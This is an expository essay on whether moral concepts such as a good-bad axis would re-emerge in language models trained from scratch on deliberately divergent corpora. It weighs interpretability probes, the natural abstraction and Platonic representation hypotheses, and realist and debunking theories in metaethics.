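# Training models on deliberately different corpora to test whether moral concepts re-emerge

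## The question and why shared human text makes it hard

A language model learns to continue text by training on large amounts of it. Two models built by different companies will both rank helping a stranger above robbing one. They might agree because any system that learns about social life comes to distinguish right from wrong in much the same way. The agreement could equally arise because both companies trained their models on the same books, newspapers and web pages, in which people have condemned robbery for centuries. A small number of studies test these explanations by training models on deliberately different material and checking whether a common moral distinction still appears.

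The agreement extends well beyond one easy example. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, three from American companies and two from Chinese ones. Without extended reasoning, all five gave the same verdict on 79. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance, and most of those were cases that moral philosophers also dispute. Because Madur chose the scenarios, the 79 doesn't measure how much of morality the models agree on.

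*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 500 short moral questions. Three leading models agreed with one another in 91.2% of pairwise comparisons, while the human annotators agreed in 88.1%. Models and people who judged an everyday act wrong also picked, from a list of ten principles, the ones that made it wrong. The gap was wider for these reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in choices was 0.69 among the models, 0.42 among the people and 0.35 between people and models. Learning from the same text would produce this pattern, although human annotators also tire and misread, which lowers their score. The low overlap between people and models also shows that the same verdict can rest on different grounds, so matching verdicts are weak evidence of a matching concept.

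### What a model takes from its corpus

A corpus is the body of text or other records on which developers train a model. The model begins as a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. Training software feeds it a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the software adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable, repeating this process an enormous number of times. In most human writing, a robbery tends to lead to arrest, shame or revenge and seldom to thanks, so a network that learns this pattern predicts better. A model can therefore learn moral distinctions because they improve its predictions, without anyone telling it that robbery is wrong, and it also learns whatever slant the writers gave those distinctions.

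Each layer of the network turns text into a list of numbers called activations. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the list has 2,048 entries at each of 16 layers. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, where passages with related meanings usually lie near each other. A direction is a line in this space along which some property of the input varies. A moral axis is a direction along which activations shift steadily one way as the acts or situations in the text go from morally bad to morally good.

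Researchers look for directions by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. The probe computes a score *w·h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. The direction is given by *w*. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used probes to separate moral sentences from neutral ones in models trained only on unlabelled text. A direction that only detects moral subject matter is not a moral axis, because it doesn't distinguish "she returned the wallet" from "she stole the wallet".

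A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it inherits nothing from an earlier model. Adaptation continues training an existing model on new text, which takes far less compute but preserves much of what the model learned before. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, followed an image model through ten rounds of adaptation to a new task. They measured how closely the directions from one image to another still matched those in the original model. In the deeper layers, the match fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.72. An image model with a different training history began at 0.48 on the same measure, so the adapted model remained much closer to the original than a separately trained one was. Moral content in language models may behave differently, but this result is a good reason not to treat an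 adapted model as if it had been trained from scratch.

### How far existing models share a source

Shang and colleagues also compared 19 language models and found a close match between them, averaging 0.91 for directions between concepts such as "dog" and "cat". They call the models independently trained, but explain that most of them (the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families) draw on overlapping collections of web pages, computer code, books and Wikipedia. They write that complete independence of training data is "unattainable" at this scale, and that separating the effect of shared data from the effect of a shared world remains an open question.

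Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) raise the same difficulty about the whole field in *Introducing talkie*, which presents a model they trained only on English text from before 1931. Modern models all learned from the web, either directly or through the output of other models trained on it. They therefore ask how much of our supposed knowledge about language models concerns human language and culture in general, and how much concerns this one dataset. The five-way agreement on the 79 unanimous moral verdicts may likewise reflect the web rather than five independent sources.

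### Four explanations of agreement

The *shared-text explanation* holds that models agree about morality because they learned from overlapping human writing. Several findings lean towards it. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models' preferences over outcomes grow more alike as the models get larger, and names overlapping training data as the likely cause. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the sameness of models' outputs back to base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. This would fit an origin in the corpora, but the study did not analyse them. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) judges the similarity between most of the models it tested to be closer to shared data statistics than to a universal abstraction, but leaves the question open. If shared text fully explains moral agreement, that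 agreement should shrink as the corpora overlap less. Models trained on corpora that teach opposite lessons about an act should place it at opposite ends of a moral scale.

Two corpora can share no documents and still come from the same kind of author. Every human writer has had a body that can be hurt, a childhood spent depending on others, and neighbours who might cheat. One possible explanation for moral agreement between models is therefore *shared human nature and circumstances*, meaning that different texts carry similar moral distinctions because people with similar lives wrote them. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, make a general version of this argument about the structure common to models of text, images and sound. They note that all these records come from human brains and from equipment built to suit human senses, under the conditions of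 one planet, so the common structure might be "Earth-universal and universe-local". If this explanation is right, moral agreement should persist even when the corpora share no documents, at least on matters that all human societies face. It should weaken when the corpus describes beings who live under quite different conditions.

A study of six languages gives weaker support to this view than it first seems to, because it compares languages within each model and so doesn't remove the common source. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, found that models' moral verdicts varied considerably with the language of the question, while their reasoning stayed similar. In the model they examined most closely, appeals to overall consequences dominated in five of the six languages. When they traced responses back to training data, only about 3% of the text matched word for word,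 and the related sources differed by language in type and cultural origin. But each model had learned all its languages in a single set of weights, so abstractions picked up from English, the language in which the models generally scored best, could have served the other five.

The third candidate is that what looks like a moral axis might be a *generic good-or-bad signal*, most obviously valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant something is. A model that tracked only valence would still rank helping someone above robbing them, because being helped is pleasant and being robbed is unpleasant. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, shows that language models carry valence as a direction, and that pushing activations along it shifts neutral prompts towards good news. Valence also affects moral judgment. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026),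 adding positive emotion to a situation raised most models' ratings of its moral acceptability, and adding negative emotion lowered them. Only one of the human annotators showed this full pattern. The signal need not be emotional. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all 14 models it examined, moral sentences and sentences about other norms shared a direction running from unacceptable to acceptable.

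Making corpora more different does little to expose such a signal, because models would learn it from almost any record of creatures for whom things go well or badly. Their agreement should therefore survive nearly every change of corpus. The test cases have to expose the signal instead. A generic signal should rank a sunny day above a flat tyre as readily as it ranks help above robbery, and valence should fail as a guide when the pleasant act is not the right one, as with a painful confession or a theft that everyone enjoys.

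Finally, the distinction might be a *natural abstraction*, a concept that many different learners would form because the structure of their environment favours it. Wherever agents can help, harm, deceive and repay one another, knowing which acts are cooperative and which are exploitative helps to predict who will be trusted and who will be attacked. A learner might then find the distinction useful whatever kind of agents are involved. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes a loosely related idea about language in general, that languages share the most abstract levels of their structure and differ at the surface. If the moral distinction is a natural abstraction, it should reappear even in models trained on corpora about non-human societies, provided that those societies contain this kind of interaction, and it should fade when an experimenter removes the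 interaction.

These explanations can all be true at once. Even if today's models copied the distinction from people, people might have it because it is a natural abstraction. Evidence for the shared-text explanation in existing models is therefore not evidence against the others, and means only that studying those models cannot settle the question.

### The basic experiment

The obvious remedy is to choose divergent corpora, meaning training sets that share as little moral content and ancestry as possible, train one model from scratch on each with the same architecture, and give all the models the same test. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) ran this kind of experiment but did not test moral concepts. They trained small models on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and on a mixture of child-directed speech, dialogue and simple encyclopedia text,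 with 10 million or 37 million words from each. Models trained on the mixture scored higher in all 20 matched comparisons on a grammar test, while those trained on the *Britannica* scored higher in 18 of 20 on a test of keeping track of objects as they move between boxes.

A moral version of this experiment would need more than one model per corpus, because both exceptions on the object-tracking test appeared only when the researchers repeated training from a different random start. It would also need comparable non-moral questions. The corpus changes general skills, so a model may fail a moral test because it cannot understand the sentences, and these questions would show whether that had happened.

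Using an identical architecture removes one difference between the models but also introduces some similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. On the measure that Shang and colleagues used, untrained networks scored near zero. The similarity due to architecture alone therefore depends on the measure, so any claim of moral convergence needs an untrained pair for comparison.

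### Four grades of separation

Experiments differ mainly in how much of the common source they remove. *Adapted models*, which are existing models trained further on, say, the texts of one religion, remove the least. If two models adapted to rival traditions still share a moral axis, all four explanations can account for it, because both models may have kept the axis from their earlier training. It would be more informative if a little further training reversed the axis, since that would show the axis is not very robust.

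With *separate human corpora*, each model is trained from scratch on text from its own tradition or period. This is the lowest grade at which the shared-text explanation can fail, and it can fail only if the corpora are truly separate. Leakage undermines the separation when material that the researchers meant to exclude gets in, such as a modern introduction printed in an old book. Shared ancestry also undermines it, since two traditions may have quoted, translated or argued with each other long before anyone compiled a corpus. Even if the separation were perfect, humans would still have written both corpora.

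*Invented worlds* go further because their inhabitants need not have human bodies, families or fears. The experimenter specifies the inhabitants, rules and events of a generated environment and trains models on records of it. Ramidi and Scharp propose simulated worlds for a similar purpose, because the experimenter knows the true structure and can check whether models recover it. In these worlds, shared human circumstances and natural abstraction finally predict different results. However, if a person or an existing language model writes the stories, human morality can return through the choice of plots and adjectives.

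The highest grade is *agents without text*. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error from rewards while acting on one another, and their training need not include any human text. But a reward is a good-or-bad signal, so such an agent will almost certainly represent what is good for itself. The experimenter has to show that it also represents something else, such as whether an act treats another agent well.

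The more completely models are separated from shared human text, the more a common test depends on the experimenter's own idea of morality. Two adapted models can read the same sentence about a robbery. But a model trained on text from an invented world may have no word for property, and an agent trained without text has no words at all, so the experimenter must decide which of its situations count as robbery before comparing anything.

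### Representing a distinction and being moved by it

Even if the experiment fully succeeded, it would not show that the models are motivated by the moral concepts they learn. A model may represent the difference between helping and robbing because it is useful for prediction, yet have no tendency to prefer helping when it acts, just as an anthropologist can learn exactly which foods a community forbids and go on eating them. Testing for the motive requires observing the model's choices, since a probe tests only for the representation. Earlier work reviewed in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found gaps between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgments of concrete cases, and judging a concrete case is still different from acting in one.

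*Utility Engineering* comes closer to connecting the two. Its probes could predict from activations how highly a model ranked various outcomes. In a separate test with open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. So the rankings have some influence on what models say. But few of these preferences were moral, and a model gives up nothing by naming a painting. If models trained on divergent corpora turned out to share a moral axis, researchers would still need to test their conduct in situations where the better act forfeits some reward to learn whether any of them cared about morality.

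## What theories of abstraction and of morality predict

The idea that a moral distinction could be a natural abstraction comes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about concepts in general. Most details of an object make no difference to anything far away from it. A gas has an enormous number of molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but an engineer can work out how hard it will push on a piston from just a few quantities, such as its temperature and volume. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are compact summaries of this kind, and that learners of many different designs will arrive at approximately the same ones.

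*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this work, separates the hypothesis from the redundant information hypothesis, a mathematical proposal about which summaries are natural. Under this proposal, a natural concept summarises information that an observer could recover from many separate parts of the world. The colour of a bicycle qualifies because any small patch of the painted frame reveals it, while the position of a single scratch does not because only one patch shows it.

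### When two learners must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's. They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, *X₁* and *X₂*, but may explain them differently. Each explanation uses a latent, which is a variable that the learner infers rather than observes. Alice's latent *Λ* is natural if it meets two conditions:

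- *Mediation*: *P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)*. Once Alice knows *Λ*, one observation tells her nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: *Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)* for some functions *f₁* and *f₂*. Either observation alone is enough to work out *Λ*.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of gas in equilibrium. Measuring either chunk gives the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about the molecules in the other.

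Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob uses any latent that satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must then capture everything that *X₁* and *X₂* have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since she can compute it from either one, so Bob's latent determines hers. Conversely, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use *X₁* or *X₂* itself as his latent, and both choices determine Alice's latent only if she can compute it from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

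The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. Either batch is nearly always enough to infer the majority in the other. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

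For a moral example, let *X₁* be the record of a merchant's dealings in one town and *X₂* the record in another. If either record alone shows whether the merchant is honest, and the records have nothing else in common, then honesty is approximately a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect predictors with limited capacity to often settle on such variables, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything the observations share. They offer this as an intuition rather than as part of the proof.

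Divergent corpora violate the theorem's main assumption, that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations. Experimenters choose such corpora so that the models will disagree on those probabilities. If cheats prosper in one corpus and are exiled in the other, the two models will predict different outcomes for a cheat. The theorem's guarantee then covers only the predictions they still share, perhaps that a merchant who cheats in one town will cheat in the next.

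Even where the guarantee applies, it covers information but not ranking. Alice might code honesty as 1 and cheating as 0 while Bob does the reverse, and each could still compute the other's variable perfectly. A moral axis also needs a good end and a bad end. Two models could both distinguish honest merchants from crooked ones, while one associates honesty with admiration and the other with contempt for the gullible. The theorem also doesn't require either model to store the distinction as a direction.

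### Whether the hypothesis extends to "good"

Wentworth has given a probability of 85% or more that the things humans care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions. He is more uncertain about whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction. People can share a concept of something without valuing it in the same way. For example, two neighbouring peoples can have exactly the same concept of a cow even if one slaughters cows and the other venerates them.

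He also accepts that the abstractions a learner forms depend on what it has encountered. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but would soon form one if they moved somewhere cold. Similarly, a model trained on a corpus in which nobody ever makes a promise might lack the concept of betrayal, and this would not be evidence against the concept being natural. The fair test is whether the model learns the concept quickly once promises appear.

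In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth separates what people actually want from "goodness", meaning the messages people pass on about what others ought to value. Some of these messages, such as the rule against stealing, help build societies where people can trust one another and so get more of what they want. Others, like the rule against picking one's nose, express disgust, and a few seem designed to make children easier to manage. A corpus contains many such messages and only indirect evidence of private wants, so a model trained on it would learn goodness in this sense more readily than human values. If Wentworth is right about where the messages come from, models trained on separate human corpora should agree more closely about theft than about cleanliness or obedience to elders, a difference that a single score for "moral agreement" would hide.

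Some researchers think that language models have already found a natural abstraction of good. In *Dialogue*, the researcher known as Davidad argues that this happened somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that the newer models no longer merely mirror human values. His confidence comes partly from long conversations with the models. Gabriel Alfour replies that neither humans nor models have discovered such an abstraction. He points out that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and suspects that people elicit whatever answers suit their own psychology. Conversation can't settle the dispute because these models learned from the human web. If they give a coherent account of goodness, they might have abstracted it from social life or compressed what moral philosophers and novelists had already written.

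### Convergence that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* offers a weaker alternative, modelled on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar bodies, because both had to move quickly and efficiently through water and both had a spine. Squid hunt in the same water without a spine, and they look very different. On this view, learners form the same concept when they have similar data, similar pressures and a similar enough design, and they may no longer agree when any of these changes.

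The essay's main evidence comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about which photographs show apples, but a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make it label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could understand. To make an elephant register as a dinosaur, for example, the changes had to turn it green and add spikes. So a network could learn the human-like concept from ordinary internet photographs, but only under an extra constraint. The essay warns that human and machine concepts of goodness may overlap in the same way, agreeing on familiar cases but diverging when a system optimises hard for one of them.

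*Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and attributes shared concepts almost entirely to similarities between the learners. If this is correct, models trained on different corpora could form the same moral axis because they share an architecture, and researchers would need to repeat the basic experiment with a second, quite different architecture.

One commenter on the convergent abstraction essay applies its idea to morality. Human moral instincts look like adaptations for an intelligent primate that lives and cooperates in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so "good" might be common to all human cultures and yet mean nothing to intelligent aliens organised like ants, whose colonies consist of close relatives. Another commenter objects that instincts and concepts are different. Humans are neither completely selfish nor completely selfless, but have concepts of both. Intelligent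 ants that met and traded with strangers might likewise understand fair dealing without feeling any inclination to practise it.

The natural abstraction hypothesis and the convergent view both predict a common moral axis across separate human corpora, but their predictions differ for some invented worlds. To test this difference, the experimenter would have to change the inhabitants' family structure while keeping their opportunities to help, cheat and repay one another. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that the distinction between cooperation and exploitation would survive this change. Under the convergent view, it could weaken or become a distinction between what serves the colony and what harms it.

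### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A related hypothesis concerns the whole arrangement of a network's activations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. Their evidence is that as vision models and language models grow, the distances they assign between items become more similar. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and networks supposedly recover a model of the reality behind them.

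Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for the trend. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find one that does, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also give an idealised mathematical argument. In this argument a network learns how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance, a quantity known as pointwise mutual information:

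*PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]*

If every kind of data records the same events without losing information, then every network trained on enough data of any kind learns the same table of these values, and the networks' internal geometries are the same except for a rotation.

To apply this to morality, suppose that 10% of the episodes in a corpus include a robbery and 10% include a punishment. If the two were unrelated, 1% would include both, and the value would be log 1, or zero. In a law-abiding society, 8% might include both, which is eight times the chance rate and gives log 8, about 2.1. In a chronicle of raiders who almost never punish robbery, 0.1% might include both, which is a tenth of the chance rate and gives log 0.1, about −2.3. Models that learned these corpora perfectly would represent the relationship between robbery and punishment differently, as they should. The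 argument therefore predicts convergence between different records of the same events, but it predicts agreement between corpora that describe different societies only as far as those societies follow the same patterns.

The evidence for convergence is also disputed. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that common similarity scores rise with network width and depth even when the representations have not converged. After correcting for this, they found little evidence that the overall geometries were converging, but agreement about local neighbourhoods, meaning which items lie closest to which, remained significant. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the correction can remove the global trend when it is applied to the highest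 score across many layers, so global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the reported link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

This dispute matters for a moral axis, which needs relations that hold across the whole range of acts. Evidence about neighbours is not enough to support one. With only local agreement, every model would put theft near fraud and rescue near generosity, but the models could still lack a common line from theft and fraud at one end to rescue and generosity at the other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also distinguishes agreement about how items are related from agreement about the distances between them, and tests each at local and global scales.

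Two models might not share a moral concept even if their geometries match exactly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation alone can't determine what an internal state represents, a difficulty that philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a direction responds both to kind acts and to acts that the narrator praises, the correlation doesn't show whether it represents kindness, praise or "kindness or praise". The paper suggests examining how a system uses the representation in a task.

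### Shared structure without a shared reality

Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure but reject the Platonic explanation of it. They object that discussions conflate five claims: that a common structure exists, that it is growing, that it represents the world accurately, that its accuracy is increasing, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. The last four presuppose the first but don't follow from it. Ramidi and Scharp defend only the first, take no stand on growth or accuracy, and argue against the last.

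Ramidi and Scharp's clearest counterexample is dragons. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" occupy almost the same position in their languages, close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", although dragons don't exist. Similarly, a common position for "wrong" in models trained on different corpora would not show that wrongness exists. Ramidi and Scharp note that many philosophers deny that words like "good" and "ought" describe the world at all. Many who think these words do describe it believe that moral facts depend on more basic ones, which would also rule out a Platonic form of the good.

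They prefer to attribute the common structure to the people who made the data. Things that occur together in human experience also occur together in what humans write, photograph and record, so models trained on these records learn matching patterns. They still worry that the structure may be local to Earth, and that an intelligence from a very different planet might not arrive at a geometry compatible with ours. They call this worry "the view from Earth". Applied to morality, their account suggests that human corpora will agree, but it makes no firm prediction beyond them. This is one reason they would like to see tests in simulated worlds.

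### How far a result should move an estimate

Since nearly all of these theories expect models trained on ordinary human text to agree, finding that agreement hardly favours any of them. Bayes' theorem shows how much the choice of corpus matters. Let *N* be the claim that the moral axis is a natural abstraction and *C* the observation that separately trained models converge on it:

*P(N | C) = P(C | N) · P(N) / [ P(C | N) · P(N) + P(C | not N) · P(not N) ]*

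This example assumes a starting probability of 0.3 for *N* and a probability of 0.8 that models would converge if the axis were natural. Models that share most of their text would probably converge even if it were not, say with probability 0.7. Observing convergence would then raise the probability of *N* only from 0.3 to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.49), or 0.33. With divergent corpora, convergence would be surprising unless the axis were natural. If the probability of convergence without a natural axis is 0.2, observing it would raise the probability of *N* to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63.

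On the same figures, a failure to converge would lower the probability from 0.3 to about 0.10 if the corpora diverged, but only to about 0.22 if they shared text.

The updated probability depends mostly on the 0.2, which researchers have to justify. If the test could mistake valence for morality, or if modern text had leaked into an old corpus, models might easily converge for the wrong reason. Raising the 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the updated probability from 0.63 to 0.41. The 0.8 may also be too high, because a small model trained on little text may fail to learn even a natural concept.

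*N* is a claim about what learners represent. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not simply consist in anyone's approval. Inferring moral realism from natural abstraction requires a theory of what moral words refer to.

### Boyd and the conditions of human flourishing

The most obvious theory of this kind is Richard Boyd's, in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), which compares goodness with health. Good circulation, strength and resistance to infection tend to occur together because each helps to maintain the others, and "health" names the whole group rather than any one feature. Boyd calls such a group a homeostatic property cluster and argues that moral goodness is one too. In his view, it consists of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, and the social arrangements through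 which these goods sustain one another.

Boyd thinks the word "good" refers to this cluster because the cluster regulates how people use the word. A society that tries an arrangement and finds that it makes people miserable has some reason to stop praising it. Over time, such experience should make what people say about goodness more accurate, much as experiments have done for what they say about health.

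A homeostatic cluster resembles a natural latent, since someone who observes a few of its members can guess the rest fairly well. Boyd's theory therefore predicts a substantial common axis across separate human corpora. Agreement should be strongest where people can easily see the effects on human needs, and weaker where a ruling group has had the motive and the means to suppress what people learn about those effects. Invented beings with different needs would have a different cluster. If they neither wanted friends nor suffered from isolation, exile might not fall near the bad end of their scale.

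Convergence across human corpora would support Boyd's claim that a stable cluster exists, which his realism requires, but it would neither support nor weaken his claim about reference. An anti-realist can agree with Boyd about every human need and every mechanism that connects them, and still hold that calling the cluster "good" expresses approval of it rather than stating a further fact. Boyd's best answer is that nobody says this about other scientific terms. For example, nobody thinks that once biologists have described health completely, a separate question remains about whether it is really health. Horgan and Timmons later questioned whether goodness is like health in this respect.

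### Curry and the problems of cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry's "Morality as Cooperation" (2016) makes more specific predictions. Curry holds that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. He identifies them using the theory of non-zero-sum games, in which everyone can gain or everyone can lose, and lists seven types of solution: helping relatives, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting what others already possess.

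Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory in "Is It Good to Cooperate?" (2019), using ethnographic records of 60 societies. They looked for passages that described one of the seven types of behaviour and indicated whether the society thought it good or bad. In 961 of 962 cases, the society thought it good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of the owner. Bravery is also on Curry's list, so one cooperative value may have overridden another.

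This is among the best evidence that human societies agree on any moral matters, and many of these societies had little contact with one another. It has two defects as a substitute for divergent corpora. Outside observers trained in a few academic traditions wrote most of the records. The researchers also searched for cooperative behaviour, so the result shows that people everywhere approve of it but not how much of morality cooperation accounts for.

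Curry's theory predicts that models trained on divergent corpora will learn a common axis wherever the inhabitants of the worlds described face the same problems of cooperation, whether or not they are human. It also implies that if a world lacks one of these problems, the axis should lack the corresponding part. In an invented world where nothing can be owned, a model should still learn that returning favours is good but should have nothing corresponding to theft. If a model trained on that world placed unauthorised taking at the bad end, leakage from human text would be a likelier explanation than cooperation. The same reasoning applies to agents that learn from rewards without any text, if their environment poses these problems.

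The usual objection is that cooperation can serve terrible purposes. Slave traders kept promises to one another, and a raiding party needs loyalty and a fair division of the loot. Many people also believe they have duties to animals and future generations, who can offer nothing in return. Curry can reply that his theory explains what groups regard as moral, so the raiders' praise for loyalty confirms it. This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether raiding is wrong. The convergence Curry predicts would therefore be evidence of a common cooperation problem. To treat it as evidence for moral realism, someone would have to add that moral rightness consists in solving such problems, and the example of the raiders makes that hard to accept without restrictions on whose cooperation counts.

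### Street and the accidents of evolution

Sharon Street, in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), starts from the idea that human values might have been very different. Natural selection favoured whatever attitudes led to more descendants, and these would have differed under other conditions. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel that circumstances often called for killing another male's offspring. If they had evolved more like social insects, individuals might care about their own survival only insofar as it served the community.

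Street then asks realists how this process is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for evolution to have given humans mostly true values. Realists could answer that evolution favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths, but that is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, evolution favoured caring for one's children because it leads to more surviving children, whether or not it is also right.

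Arguments like this are called evolutionary debunking arguments. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains their logic with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone who discovers that a pill caused their belief that baobab trees are native to Australia should conclude that they have no good reason to hold it, although it might happen to be true. Joyce argues similarly that if an innate capacity that evolved to promote cooperation fully explains our moral beliefs, moral truths have no part in the explanation.

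Street and Joyce would expect separate human corpora to agree, since one species wrote them all, so that agreement doesn't support moral realism. Corpora from invented worlds would better test whether moral judgments depend on evolutionary history. Street's account predicts that models trained on truthful records of lion-like and ant-like societies would differ considerably in how they rank killing a rival's young or sacrificing oneself for the colony. If both models ranked these acts as a model of human society does, moral judgments would seem to depend less on evolutionary history than Street supposes. But the experimenter must give the inhabitants the attitudes that their history would have produced, because lion-like characters with human consciences would make convergence inevitable.

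David Enoch's "The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism" (2010) gives what is probably the best reply. If survival is at least somewhat good, then creatures that evolved to value survival and whatever promotes it will tend to have roughly correct values, even though moral truths played no part in selection. The realist then has at most a small coincidence to explain. Street's defenders can answer that Enoch relies on the judgement that survival is good, which evolution would have given him whether or not it was true.

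This exchange suggests that the content of any agreement matters as much as its extent. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolutionary arguments undermine egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's welfare, which natural selection was much less likely to produce. A common axis that favoured relatives and useful partners would fit Joyce's explanation, but one that gave weight to strangers who could never reciprocate would be harder to debunk if the corpora's authors had not encountered each other's ideas.

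Street herself concludes in favor of constructivism, which many results would fit. On this view, moral facts are whatever would result from applying a certain procedure to the attitudes a valuer already has. Different evolutionary histories would then produce different moral facts, much as different customs produce different rules of etiquette. Models that diverged along with their societies' attitudes would be tracking those facts correctly.

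### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons criticized Boyd's theory of reference in "New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth" (1991). They adapted a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam about a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers has a different chemical composition from water. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word refers to their own liquid, so when an Earthling says that water is H₂O and an inhabitant says that it isn't, they don't really disagree.

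The people of Moral Twin Earth use words like "good" and "right" as humans do, to decide how to act and to judge one another, but they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily. Horgan and Timmons suppose that the consequences of actions ultimately causally regulate how humans use these words, and that duties regulate how the twins use them. On Boyd's theory, the two groups' words then refer to different properties. A human who says it is right to break a promise to save several lives and a twin who denies it should therefore be talking past each other, like the people arguing about water. But they seem to disagree about what is right. Horgan and Timmons conclude that causal regulation does not fix what moral words mean.

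Researchers could recreate part of this story with divergent corpora. A model trained on the literature of Earth and another trained on that of Moral Twin Earth would rank most ordinary acts alike, since consequences and duties usually both favour telling the truth and helping the injured, but they would differ on whether to break a promise for a good cause. Each model would also contain a direction with the same social role, separating what people praised and felt bound to do from what they condemned.

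Researchers could easily mistake this shared role for shared content. Any society with norms will produce text in which some acts are praised and others blamed, so separate probes trained on each society's verdicts could all succeed even if the approved acts had little in common. Horgan and Timmons would regard the shared role as the reason the two populations count as disagreeing, but it is not evidence that they are describing the same property. To support Boyd, the models would have to place the same acts at the same ends of the scale from praise to blame, including acts that their corpora judge differently or never mention.

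In "Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem" (2016), Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson give a reply that connects this debate with natural abstraction. Some properties may be better candidates for reference than others because they mark more important divisions in reality. If one moral property is special in this way, both populations' words could refer to it even though they use the words differently, and at least one population would be mistaken about what has it. The realist could then explain how the two populations genuinely disagree.

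If models trained on strongly opposed corpora converged, that would give this reply some support, because very different patterns of use would have led to a single distinction. But a concept can be easy to learn for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. For example, "useful to whoever is in charge" might be among the easiest concepts to learn from any kingdom's chronicles, yet that would be no reason to think "good" refers to it.

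### What would bear on realism

Convergence would support Boyd's position more than other realist positions, and its absence would do more damage to it. If large, clean and truly separate human corpora produced no common axis even for assault or the care of children, it would be hard to argue that a single cluster of human goods had been regulating moral talk. The same result would be weaker evidence against a realism that holds moral truths to be independent of human needs. Whole societies can be wrong, and a model trained on their writings will learn their errors, just as a model trained only on ancient astronomy would put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Agreement would also support this view less, unless moral truth explains the agreement better than shared needs or shared problems do.

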